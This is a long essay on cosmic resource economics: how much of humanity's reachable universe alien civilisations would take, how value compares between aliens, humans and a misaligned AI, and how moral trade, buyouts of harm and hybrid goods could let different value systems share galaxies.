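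*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) challenges the power law. It proposes that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans appeared when they did because Earth's environment only gradually became suitable for each stage. This would weaken the argument from earliness, but if intelligent life is a probable outcome on planets like Earth, aliens should be more common.

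The argument from earliness also depends on whom we compare ourselves with. If the model is right, we are typical of young civilisations that arise in unoccupied space, so our earliness supports the model when we compare ourselves with them. But the model also implies that almost everyone who ever lives will live later, inside a grabby civilisation. Our position is very unusual compared with theirs, which counts against the model.

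We can infer less from an empty sky if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without leaving a signature our telescopes would detect. Hanson and colleagues also allow for this possibility, and accept that they could then no longer estimate the speed of expansion.

### How few expanders it would take

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) drops the hard steps and assumes every galaxy has the same constant chance of launching something, such as self-copying probes, that spreads and leaves no room for observers like us. Assuming launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would fill half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. For probes travelling near the speed of light, one galaxy in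 a billion would be enough, or about twenty launches among 20 billion galaxies.

These figures give the rate that would fill the universe, but not the actual rate. To learn more about it, Kipping considers two rules for reasoning from our own existence. The *self-sampling assumption* treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. We can infer little from it here, because even an almost full universe would have some observers in its gaps, and they too would see unoccupied space around them.

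The *self-indication assumption* favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Let *λ* be the launch rate and *k* a constant that depends on the probes' speed and starting date. The fraction of the universe filled is 1 − e^(−*kλ*). If civilisations like ours arise in proportion to *λ*, the number in unoccupied space is proportional to *λ*e^(−*kλ*). This number is largest when *kλ* = 1, at which point about 63 per cent of the universe is filled.

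### The case for an empty universe

Aliens might instead be so rare that *r* is close to zero. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that an empty sky seems puzzling only because people multiply single best guesses for very uncertain quantities. In their toy example, the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the averages gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average and almost certainly at least one. But if we draw each factor at random, about 21 per cent of galaxies have no civilisations, because several low factors together can make civilisations extremely rare.

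"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of planets where life begins. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor, and the paper's estimates of its rate span hundreds of orders of magnitude. The paper finds a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for our failure to find anyone raises this to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on how that failure is interpreted. The lack of radio signals from nearby stars changes the estimate little, while the absence of any settlement here changes it a great deal.

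Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, reply that humanity's existence is also evidence. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is *N*, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*N*). They exclude values of *N* below 0.051 because these make that chance less than 5 per cent. In their reconstruction of the original model, this reduces the share of possibilities in which *N* is below 1 from 26 to 2.4 per cent.

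The argument only accounts for civilisations arising within the observable universe. If space extends far beyond it, civilisations will arise somewhere even at much lower rates, and each will find itself at the centre of its own observable universe. Our existence then rules out low rates only with a further assumption, such as the self-indication assumption. The cutoff is also crude, since it gives full weight to a value of 0.06 and none to 0.05.

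Suppose aliens would recover 95 per cent of humanity's resources if we are not alone, and nothing if we are. Sandberg and colleagues' range for the probability that we are alone then gives an expected *r* of 0.14 to 0.58. This estimate could be too high because some aliens may never expand, or too low because the Drake equation counts only civilisations detectable now. Only about 8 per cent of interstellar gas has turned into stars so far, so many civilisations may still arise.

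### Riché's 84 per cent

Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, puts forward three hypotheses:

- *Civ-saturation:* space-faring civilisations will take most of the resources humanity could have taken, whether or not humanity expands.
- *Civ-similarity:* they would achieve about as much value per unit of resources as humanity would.
- *Existence neutrality:* both are true, so little value is lost if humanity never expands.

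His best guess is that others would recover at least 84 per cent of humanity's resources. He derived this figure from simulations Cook published in 2022, by measuring areas on a graph. Finnveden's more conservative 2019 estimate gave him 64 per cent. Both figures are averages over many hypotheses about how common civilisations are, and they depend heavily on the weight given to each hypothesis.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the sparse hypothesis, a civilisation like ours arises in only one of every hundred regions the size of our reachable universe and has that region to itself. Under the crowded hypothesis, twenty such civilisations arise in every region and each takes a twentieth of it. If one of the twenty never expanded, its neighbours would take 95 per cent of its share.

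| Weighting | Sparse : crowded | Average fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 : 1 | 48% |
| By the resources humanity would take | 20 : 1 | 5% |
| By the resources that humanity and its copies would take | 1 : 100 | 94% |

The second row suits *causal decision theory*, which judges an action by what it causes. One civilisation can make twenty times as much difference where it has no neighbours, so the sparse hypothesis gets most of the weight. The third row suits *evidential decision theory*, which also counts what an action is evidence for. In a large enough universe, exact copies of us exist elsewhere and will choose as we do, and there are far more of them if civilisations are common. Riché uses the evidential weighting and accepts that civ-saturation is mostly false without it. Under causal decision theory, he thinks *r* is at most 1 per cent using Finnveden's estimate and 50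 per cent using Cook's.

So the 84 per cent figure describes the situations in which an evidential decision theorist's choices matter most, not the chance that aliens exist. Someone who only wants to know how good the universe will be needs another reason to favour hypotheses on which alien civilisations are common. The self-indication assumption would provide one, and Riché gets 90 per cent by using it.

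He also considers two adjustments. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth in the billion or more years that it stays habitable, which would raise *r*. But aliens might arrive billions of years later than we would have, after many stars had burned out. His rough allowance for this delay lowers the figure from 84 per cent to 79.

People who treat everything humanity leaves unused as lost are implicitly setting *r* at zero. Our ignorance about the origin of life doesn't justify that, even if we know too little to put any number on *r*.

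### Should we expect aliens to be about as good as us?

Civ-similarity relies on a principle of mediocrity. We can regard humanity as a random draw from the civilisations capable of expanding into space. Unless we know something that sets us apart, we should expect our use of galaxies to be about as good as the average civilisation's.

Two civilisations can have the same expected value even if their outcomes would differ enormously. Suppose one civilisation in ten would achieve 0.3 and the rest nothing. If we do not know which civilisations are in the good tenth, the expected value is 0.03 for humanity and for any alien civilisation. The argument depends on this ignorance, and fairly weak evidence that humanity is in the good tenth would make the expected values unequal. If that evidence raised the chance from 10 to 20 per cent, humanity's expected value would double.

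One commenter objected that people can make humanity's future better or worse by working on it, so the choice of which version to use as a guide to aliens is arbitrary. Riché replied that this matters little as long as the versions differ by less than about 1 per cent. But he also thinks that releasing a misaligned AI would be strongly negative. If so, a serious effort to align AI could change the value of humanity's future by far more than 1 per cent.

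**Selection for expansion.** The aliens who own galaxies are not typical. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, at *n* = 6, for us to expect even one other civilisation to have existed in our galaxy before now, more than ten thousand civilisations must fail to become grabby for each one that does. If that many do fail, the few that expand could be very unusual.

Faster expansion magnifies the effect, because the volume a civilisation fills before it meets anyone grows with the cube of its speed. If a tenth of expanding civilisations spread at 0.8 of the speed of light and the rest at 0.4, the faster group would at first hold 47 per cent of the territory.

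Hanson and colleagues expect selection to favour behaviour that leads to colonisation, whatever its motive. Such selection need not lower *a*. Like human settlers, aliens who want happy societies can expand first and build those societies later, so selection works against contentment with one's own planet more than against kindness. Selection also favours wanting ever more of something, which might be welfare or monuments. Humanity would face the same pressures if it expanded, so the right comparison is with a humanity that has already gone through them.

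Concern for strangers may be a contingent feature of human morality that depends on how our brains work or on accidents of our cultural history. Humans also seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, which might mean that most intelligent species are less compassionate than we are. However, a species probably can't build spacecraft unless many unrelated individuals cooperate, which may require something like trust and fairness. But members of a group can trust one another and still be indifferent to everyone outside it, including the digital minds that do the group's work.

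Aliens might also feel nothing. They would then be less likely to value good experiences, but also less likely to cause suffering, unless they built minds that could feel.

If correct values are the ones a human evaluator would endorse on reflection, other humans probably start closer to them than aliens do. An alien evaluator could say the same about its own species, and if moral antirealism is true, neither would be mistaken. Under moral realism, however, having values close to ours is an advantage only if humans are unusually good at finding the moral facts, so preferring that humans control the resources may be mere bias.

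An evaluator who thinks realism is 60 per cent likely might expect aliens to create as much value as humans would with the same resources if it is true, and a tenth as much if it is false. On average, aliens would then create 64 per cent as much value as humans. An estimate like this seems a better default than assuming that the two would do equally well, though the inputs are guesses.

### What is lost if humanity never expands

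Let *h* be the value-efficiency of a human-controlled future. On a linear view, the value lost per unit of the resources humanity would have taken is

*h* − *r* × *a*.

The table scores both uses against empty space and takes *h* as 0.03. The percentages give the loss as a fraction of *h*.

| Alien value-efficiency (*a*) | Value lost if *r* = 0.84 | Value lost if *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice human, 0.06 | −0.0204 (−68%) | 0.006 (20%) |
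| Equal, 0.03 | 0.0048 (16%) | 0.018 (60%) |
| Half, 0.015 | 0.0174 (58%) | 0.024 (80%) |
| Zero | 0.03 (100%) | 0.03 (100%) |
| Negative, −0.03 | 0.0552 (184%) | 0.042 (140%) |

If aliens do as well as humans and *r* is 0.84, human extinction loses only about a sixth of the value. Riché assumes they do 90 per cent as well, which makes the loss about a quarter. He concludes that preventing human extinction matters much less for the long-run future than people think. If aliens would create nothing of value, *r* makes no difference. If they would make things worse, humanity does good partly by keeping galaxies away from them, so humanity's survival matters more when *r* is high.

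When *r* is 0.84, humanity's expansion makes the universe worse if aliens would create over 19 per cent more value than humans with the same resources. When *r* is 0.4, aliens would have to create over two and a half times as much. Nobody can compare two unknown civilisations precisely enough to detect a 19 per cent difference, so anyone who accepts both of Riché's hypotheses should be unsure whether humanity's expansion adds value.

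### A misaligned AI is not a typical civilisation

Riché argues that even if little value is lost by handing galaxies to aliens, it doesn't follow that little is lost by letting a misaligned AI take them. Humanity and alien species are drawn from the same pool of evolved civilisations, each of which has some chance of aligning its own AI, whereas a misaligned AI comes only from civilisations that have failed to do so.

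Suppose every civilisation has an even chance of success, and its future is worth 0.05 if it succeeds and 0.01 if it fails. Before anyone knows Earth's outcome, humanity's future and the aliens' future each have an expected value of 0.03. Once we learn that Earth's AI is misaligned, the value of humanity's future drops to 0.01, while the aliens' stays at 0.03. With *r* at 0.84, the aliens' use of the resources would be worth 0.0252.

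| What expands from Earth | Its own use | Gain over leaving the resources to others |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 0.05 | 0.0248 |
| Misaligned AI | 0.01 | −0.0152 |
| Unknown, even chance of each | 0.03 | 0.0048 |

On these numbers, a misaligned AI that spreads through space is worse than human extinction, even though its own use of the galaxies has positive value. Raising the chance that whatever leaves Earth is aligned therefore matters much more than raising the chance that something leaves. Preventing a misaligned AI from expanding would also be useful.

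Changing either of two inputs could reverse this result. At *r* = 0.05, the misaligned AI adds 0.0085, because the resources would otherwise mostly go unused. The AI might also be closer to human values than the average alien is, since it learned from human writing. If aliens achieve only 0.005, the AI adds 0.0058 even at *r* = 0.84. So whether to prefer aliens to a misaligned AI depends partly on whether shared ancestry or successful alignment does more to bring an owner's values close to the correct ones.

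### What this changes for bargaining

If aliens already hold much of the universe, a deal among people on Earth covers only a small part of the resources at stake. Suppose humanity ends up with 0.15 per cent of the galaxies it could have reached if there were no aliens, and people with the correct values own 1 per cent of those. They then hold 0.0015 per cent of the total. But *s* counts every holder of the correct values, whatever their species. If such holders also own 1 per cent of alien resources, *s* is still 0.01, although most of the holders who could trade with that share are not human.

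Civilisations that meet could trade across the border or fight over it, and Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about which. Distance would make any agreement hard to negotiate. At the galaxy density they use, a territory of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies has a radius of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 billion light-years. A settler at the border would wait at least twice that many years for instructions requested from the home planet. Each civilisation would therefore have to either authorise its frontier settlers to make deals or decide its terms before they set out.

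Other aliens will always be out of reach. Nobody can exchange goods or threats with them, so the only possible cooperation is the kind that requires no contact.

Nearby aliens also affect bargains among humans. Suppose a galaxy's owner would use it in a way worth −0.02. Paying the owner to leave it empty gains 0.02 only if it stays empty. If aliens would then take the galaxy and use it in a way worth −0.05, the payment makes things worse, unless somebody stays behind to guard it.

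## How much compromise recovers when others' uses are neutral, good or harmful

Paying an owner to leave a galaxy empty is only one of the bargains that holders of the correct values could strike with everyone else. What a bargain is worth depends on what would happen without it. On a linear view, the value of the whole before any bargain is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *v*,

where *s* is again the share that holders of the correct values control. With *s* at 1 per cent, the total runs from about 11 per cent of the best when *v* is 0.1 to about −9 per cent when *v* is −0.1.

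Setting the total to zero gives the *break-even harm*, at which the others' bad uses exactly cancel the good ones:

−*v* = *s* / (1 − *s*).

The break-even harm per unit is about 0.0101 for a 1 per cent share, 0.11 for a 10 per cent share, and 1 for a 50 per cent share. A small group's break-even harm almost equals its share, so a group that owns a millionth of the universe can offset harm of only about a millionth per unit. Harm well below the threshold still matters, because with *v* at −0.005, the low end of the range for ordinary owners, the others cancel half of what a group with a 1 per cent share achieves.

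### Exchanging galaxies

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

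Owners of galaxies could do the same if they valued different things. Suppose holders of the correct values give up *p* galaxies for every galaxy they receive. They lose *p* × (1 − *v*), because the new owners will use what they receive at *v*, and they gain 1 − *v* on the galaxy they acquire. The net gain is

(1 − *v*) × (1 − *p*).

If one galaxy can be traded for ten, *p* is 0.1. The gain per galaxy acquired is then 0.9 if the others' uses are worthless, 0.45 if they are half as good as the best, and 0.99 if they are harmful with *v* = −0.1. If the others insist on trading one for one, the exchange gains nothing, whatever they do with their galaxies.

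The table shows how two kinds of bargain would affect the holders of a 1 per cent share. In the first, they trade everything they own for ten times as much and end up with 10 per cent. In the second, they give the others an amount equal to 0.1 per cent of the others' resources in return for an end to all harm, and keep the rest of their galaxies.

| Others' value-efficiency (*v*) | No bargain | Exchange at one for ten | Payment to stop harm |
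|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.19 | nothing to stop |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | nothing to stop |
| −0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| −0.1 | −0.089 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

In the last row, the two bargains achieve almost the same result, but the payment requires only a tenth of the share. Doing both would bring the total to 0.099.

### Buying out harm

Victoria could also pay people to become vegetarians. Ord points out that some people are close to giving up meat anyway, so a modest sum would leave them better off by their own standards. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a cosmic version in which people who want to prevent suffering pay others, in stars and planets, to replace algorithms that suffer with slightly costlier ones that don't. He compares this to the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a polluter and its neighbours can bargain over pollution.

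Let *h* be the harm per unit of the others' resources, so that *h* = −*v*, and let *c* be the price of removing it, as a fraction of those resources. If the others' galaxies and the payment itself are worth nothing afterwards, the total becomes

*s* − (1 − *s*) × *c*.

With *s* at 0.01 and *c* at 0.001, this is 0.01 − 0.00099, or about 0.9 per cent of the best, up from about −9 per cent. The buyers gain 0.098, nearly ten times what their whole share was worth, and give up only a tenth of that share.

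They gain so much by giving up so little because the harm depends on how bad the others' uses are by the correct values, and it extends over ninety-nine of every hundred galaxies. What they must offer the owners to change those uses depends instead on what the owners would lose by their own values. An owner who runs miserable workers because they are slightly more efficient loses only that small gain in efficiency by switching.

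In an earlier example, owners used painful methods for 20 per cent of their tasks, and in nine out of ten of those cases a painless method needed at most 1 per cent more resources. Compensating them for switching in those cases would take at most 0.18 per cent of their resources. But if the harm is 0.1 and comes evenly from all the painful tasks, a tenth of it remains, and the total is still negative, at −0.0017. To remove the remaining harm, the buyers should therefore accept using up to 50 per cent more resources on those tasks, though their share would run out at about 40 per cent.

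### When harm costs too much

Removing harm is worthwhile only if *c* is less than *h*. A group has enough resources to remove all of it only if *c* is no more than *s* / (1 − *s*), which is the break-even formula again. The next table keeps the share at 1 per cent and the harm at 0.1.

| Price (*c*) | What the holders of the correct values should do | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Remove all the harm and keep nine-tenths of their share | 0.009 |
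| 0.005 | Remove all the harm and keep half of their share | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | Remove all the harm with almost their whole share | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | Spend everything to remove a fifth of the harm | −0.079 |
| 0.2 | Pay for nothing | −0.089 |

At a price of 0.05, a linear view implies that the group should give up everything good it could have built, and that the universe will still be much worse than an empty one. Few people would welcome this conclusion.

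Owners who want the harmful thing itself will demand a lot in return for giving it up. Tomasik describes deep ecologists who want to preserve wild ecosystems along with the suffering in them. Lifelike robot animals that feel no pain might satisfy some of them, but he notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett would be less satisfied with "robot beasties" in his woods than with real predators. An owner who wants as many such ecosystems as possible will give up a galaxy of them only for another galaxy, and will fill that one with predators too, so the trade just moves the harm.

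Some owners won't sell at any price. Tomasik cites research finding that offering people money to violate a sacred value makes them less willing to compromise. They are more willing if the other side gives up something sacred in return, so a buyer may have to make a moral concession instead of offering galaxies.

Once agents know that someone will pay to prevent harm, they have a reason to cause or threaten it. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they believed the offers made things worse overall. This is less reassuring when there are many buyers, because each gains from their own deal and bears only part of the harm from encouraging others. Forethought worries more about extortion, in which an agent commits to making the world worse by someone else's values unless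 they hand over resources. Even if nobody carried out a threat, holders of the correct values could lose most of what they own, especially if they refuse on principle to make threats themselves. Threats that agents carry out are worst on views that weigh bads more heavily than goods, and on views that count the two separately and cap only the goods. If threats used 0.1 per cent of all resources and were as bad per unit as the best use is good, they would reduce total value by 0.001 on a linear view with equal weights. If bads counted a hundred times as much, the loss would be 0.1, ten times what a 1 per cent share can achieve. Forethought says that it has not looked deeply into the problem, and that researchers publish little about it because publicity could make threats more likely. It also doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

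### Where the gains come from

Tomasik illustrates the general case with deep ecologists and animal welfarists who compete to control the future. Each side scores total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care more about species diversity and large animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove the animals the ecologists value least and keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes such a deal might be worth 60 to each side.

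He plots what one side gets against what the other gets. A straight line between the two total victories shows what each side can expect from fighting, depending on its odds of winning. If the two sides' values are not exactly opposed, the best available deals lie on a curve that bulges out beyond this line. On one of his curves, when the welfarists get *x*, the ecologists get 100 − *x*²/100, so an equal deal gives each side about 62.

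A deal need not treat the two sides equally. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, so both do better than by fighting. Tomasik dislikes this inequality but sees no way around it, since a side will refuse a deal that offers it less than it expects from fighting.

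Sometimes the curve doesn't bulge. If one agent wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and both value them linearly, then a guaranteed two-thirds of the universe is worth exactly as much to the first as a two-thirds chance of all of it. An agent with increasing returns would even prefer to fight. Suppose it thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size. Half of all matter would give it a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of everything is worth half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

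The simplest gains from compromise come when groups want different places. In Forethought's example, most people think a common-sense utopia is nearly ideal, and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy. The utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority gives up galaxies it had little use for, so both get almost everything they want.

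Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the same reasoning to humans and *super-beneficiaries*, digital minds that get far more welfare from the same resources than humans can. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Most humans might consider it at least 90 per cent as good as humans having everything, since 0.01 per cent of the reachable galaxies is still 2 million galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom would also include measures against the efficient production of misery, even if these left humans somewhat worse off, because humanity can thrive without such production and many moral views hold that it should be avoided.

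**Kind of resource.** Groups can also gain by specialising in different resources. Tomasik suggests that paperclip makers would want planets for their iron and carbon, while groups that run vast numbers of minds would want stars for their energy. Suppose two groups each own half the planets and half the stars. The first gets 90 per cent of its value from planets and 10 per cent from stars, and the second gets the reverse. If they swap so that the first owns all the planets and the second owns all the stars, each goes from 50 to 90 per cent of the value it would get from owning everything.

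**Timing.** Someone who discounts the future by 1 per cent a year values resources that arrive in a thousand years at less than 1/20,000 of what they would be worth to them today. Most galaxies will take millions of years to reach, so such a person should be willing to sell their claim to those galaxies for almost anything they can have now. Patient buyers could acquire most of the universe this way, as long as they have something to offer early on.

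**Risk.** An egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself gains little from a one-in-a-million chance of controlling everything. A deal that promises her the copy raises her chance of getting it from one in a million to nearly 1, and the other side gives up almost nothing. Tomasik notes that only one side needs to be risk-averse for this to work, just as insurers profit from customers who are more risk-averse than themselves. Some risks will remain even with advanced technology. Forethought gives the example of a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled, which cautious owners could sell to less cautious ones.

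Opponents can also gain by not working against each other. Ord imagines two colleagues who plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. If both think well of Oxfam, they can give it the $2,000 instead without changing the balance of the campaign. If one of them had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each. Rivals in space could likewise save the resources they would otherwise use for weapons and border defences.

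### Near galaxies for some, far galaxies for others

The online essay *Stratified Utopia* extends the Milky Way division to the whole cosmos. It contrasts *mundane* values, such as raising children, being admired by friends and protecting sacred places, with *exotic* values, such as maximising total welfare. Mundane values mostly concern what happens soon and near Earth, while exotic values apply equally to distant galaxies and the far future. The essay therefore proposes dividing the cosmos into shells around Earth. The innermost shell looks like our world without extreme poverty or factory farming. Shells further out have much longer lives, customised bodies and virtual worlds, and the outermost hold whatever arrangements of matter best satisfy exotic values.

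It supports this division with a simple bargaining model. The mundane side values near resources 100 times as much as far ones, and the exotic side does the reverse. If each side starts with half of each kind, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything near and the exotic side takes everything far, each scores 100.

The essay's author thinks this outcome has only about a 5 per cent chance of happening. The estimate multiplies the chances of four premises:

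- resources go to whichever values want them most (75 per cent);
- mundane and exotic values have similar influence when the division takes place (50 per cent);
- they still want different resources at that time (45 per cent);
- the division lasts (30 per cent).

Several things could undermine the third premise. Someone with mundane values might tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, which would lead it to acquire distant galaxies. Rivals for status might each want to own more than the other. People might also come to care about distant minds as they learn more.

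One reader objected that some people's utopias are terrible by other people's standards. The reader saw no possible compromise between someone who thinks wild nature is a hell of suffering and someone who thinks living in an AI-managed environment would be torture. The author replied that people who worry about wild animals usually care about scale, so distant galaxies matter more to them than Earth does. But the author had no good answer for someone who would count any suffering on Earth as a total loss, and added sacred sites claimed by two religions as another hard case. The reader also complained that the argument had worked backwards from an attractive conclusion, and the author accepted this. The reader estimated that the plan would waste more than 90 per cent of the universe's value.

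For a linear view, the plan's main weakness is that it assigns the far galaxies to "exotic values" as a group, without specifying which exotic values will control them. Dividing the cosmos into near and far removes only the competitors who are easily satisfied. If ten groups with incompatible linear views divide the outer shells equally, the one with the correct view still gets only a tenth of them.

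### Keeping the bargain

Ord says moral trade requires two kinds of trust. If Paul agrees to stop eating meat in a deal with Victoria, she needs *factual trust* that he has really stopped and *counterfactual trust* that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts almost unbreakable and negotiation very easy, which would largely solve the problem of factual trust. Counterfactual trust is harder to secure with a contract, since a buyer could still pay an owner to give up a painful method that the owner was about to abandon anyway.

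Distance makes both problems worse. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. Representatives from its edge would need 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take just as long to get back. He thinks it would be easiest to agree before the first probes leave, either by assigning each group its own region or by sending the same agreed mixture of values everywhere. If every region contains all the groups, they can watch one another locally. But values may drift over billions of years, and the agreement would then bind agents who no longer want it.

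Shulman and Bostrom also think a good compromise is harder to keep stable than to describe, because digital minds might come to outnumber humans and overturn it. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the compromise. This raises the question of whether it is fair to design minds so that they will consent.

### When value has a ceiling

On a bounded view that has a low ceiling and aggregates goods and bads jointly, even a tiny share of resources can be enough without trade, as long as others' uses are not bad on balance.

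If others' uses are bad, compromise matters more than it does on any linear view. The table uses the earlier curve *x* / (1 + *x*), where *x* is the number of star systems' worth of value, and applies the same curve to bads with the sign reversed. It assumes that the others produce only bads when *v* is negative, and that removing harm takes 0.1 per cent of their resources.

| Situation, with a 1% share | Linear | Low ceiling, joint | Low ceiling, separate |
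|---|---|---|---|
| Others produce nothing that matters | 0.01 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Others are harmful, *v* = −0.1 | −0.089 | about −1 | about 0 |
| A payment removes all the harm | 0.009 | about 1 | about 1 |
| A payment removes all but a billionth of the harm | 0.009 | about 1 | about 0 |

Under joint aggregation, the payment raises the future's score from nearly the worst possible to nearly the best. The buyers could stop after removing about 91 per cent of the harm, because the total would then be positive and further improvement would add almost nothing to the score.

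Under separate aggregation, bargains have to remove almost all of the harm. Even one-billionth of the original harm is about 10¹² star systems' worth of bads, which is enough to reach the floor and cancel the goods. Ordinary bargains are unlikely to remove that much, since a single owner who refuses to sell could ruin the result.

Compromise also helps on views with intermediate ceilings. On the curve used earlier, *x* / (0.1 + *x*), rescaled so that perfect use scores 1, a 1 per cent share scores 0.10 if the other uses are worthless. If exchange raises the share to 10 per cent, the score rises to 0.55, and the future becomes mostly-great. On a linear view, the same exchange raises the score only from 0.01 to 0.1.

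### Verdicts for each type of view

Forethought asks whether trade could lead to a mostly-great future if a minority, perhaps as small as one in a million weighted by power, accepts the correct moral view and acts on it. Its answers depend heavily on whether agents carry out threats.

| Correct view | If threats use a small but meaningful part of resources | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
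| Ceiling on goods, joint aggregation, bads not much heavier | Mostly-great future likely | Within reach |
| Ceiling on goods, joint aggregation, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Ceiling on goods, separate aggregation | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best | Within reach |
| No ceiling on goods, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, but unlikely if other linear views want incompatible things | Unlikely through trade |
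| No ceiling on goods, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely through trade |

The last column's verdict for separate aggregation seems too optimistic. Preventing threats doesn't prevent the suffering that owners cause as a by-product, and under separate aggregation a few star systems' worth of bads would be too much, whatever their cause. The verdict for joint aggregation with heavy bads also depends on whether these by-products are rare enough.

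Forethought is pessimistic about compromise between linear views because the aims of these views are so specific. If each of two linear views can achieve high value only with its own very particular arrangement of matter, neither gains much by compromising over what to build, unless there is a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that scores highly on both views.

Trade can also be blocked from the start if a majority votes to ban things that it doesn't care about but a minority values greatly, because the minority then can't buy them at any price. Concentrated power also makes it less likely that any powerful person holds the correct values. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of holding them, then with a thousand powerful people at least one almost certainly does, but with ten the chance is under 10 per cent. People with the correct values hold an expected 1 per cent of resources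 in both cases, so without trade, concentration doesn't change expected value on a linear view. It greatly reduces expected value on a view with a low ceiling, because one such person with a tenth of the universe achieves hardly more than one with a thousandth.

### How large a share could linear values get?

If the correct view is linear, much depends on how many other people hold linear views of any kind, because those people will also want the distant galaxies. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 in *N* people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, then about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences will be altruists. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of the population has linear preferences.

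Suppose wealth is equal, everyone with easily satisfied wants sells their distant galaxies for very little, and people with linear preferences divide those galaxies equally. If 1 per cent of people hold the correct values, their share of the galaxies after trade depends on how common linear preferences are.

| People with linear preferences of any kind | Share held by the correct values after trade |
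|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |

The third row matches Forethought's guess, provided all the altruists hold the correct values. If only a tenth of them do, the correct values' share is 0.1 per cent before trade and 1 per cent afterwards. If the other uses are worthless, then on a linear view a mostly-great future requires a share of more than half, so linear preferences would have to be very rare outside the group with the correct values.

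Forethought gives reasons to expect linear views to be rare and reasons to expect them to be common. Few people today have preferences about the whole cosmos, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead many more people to linear views. Great wealth could also lead people to them, once their other wants are satisfied.

The timing of a bargain matters. People who still have unmet ordinary wants might give up distant galaxies in return for health, security and comfort. Once they are rich enough to have all three, they will want more of whatever they value linearly, and will ask for far more in return for the same galaxies. An early deal would therefore require offering them less, but the people seeking the galaxies would have had less time to work out which values are correct.

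MacAskill also drew on arguments about convergence and trade when he estimated that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth 5 to 10 per cent of the best future. His estimate in *What We Owe the Future* was less than 1 per cent. According to Forethought, he raised it to nearly 10 per cent after hearing some of these arguments, then lowered it a little after studying them more closely. Because the estimate already includes the gains from trade, an evaluator who used it as *v* and then added the gains from a bargain would count those gains twice.

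## Using the same resources to satisfy two value systems at once

*Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing the cosmos into near and far shells, but this works only while the two sides want different places. When both want the same galaxies, they can still gain by agreeing on what to build there. In Forethought's standard example, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. If they divided the galaxies, each group might fill its half with beings who have only the quality it values. Instead, they could fill every galaxy with beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

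Such a use of resources is a *hybrid good*, and two views are *resource-compatible* if some single use of the same resources satisfies both almost fully. The two sides don't have to agree about what is best. Each side's ideal galaxy could be nearly worthless to the other, and a third design could still please both. (The phrase has a different meaning in the philosophy of wellbeing. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *Hybrid Goods*, use it for goods whose value to a person depends partly on that person's attitudes and partly on objective features.)

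### One mind or two

Economists call it *joint production* when one process yields two products. A sheep provides both wool and mutton, so a farmer who wants both needs less pasture than if each came from a separate animal. Creating beings that have both bliss and wisdom saves resources in the same way, because both goods need a working mind.

The resources saved by combining two goods in one mind depend on how much of the mind serves both. Suppose a blissful mind and a wise mind each use one unit of resources, and a fraction *f* of that unit runs parts that both bliss and wisdom need, such as memory and attention. A mind that is both blissful and wise then uses *f* + 2(1 − *f*), or 2 − *f*, units. Each unit of resources therefore yields 1/(2 − *f*) of the most bliss it could produce, and the same fraction of the most wisdom.

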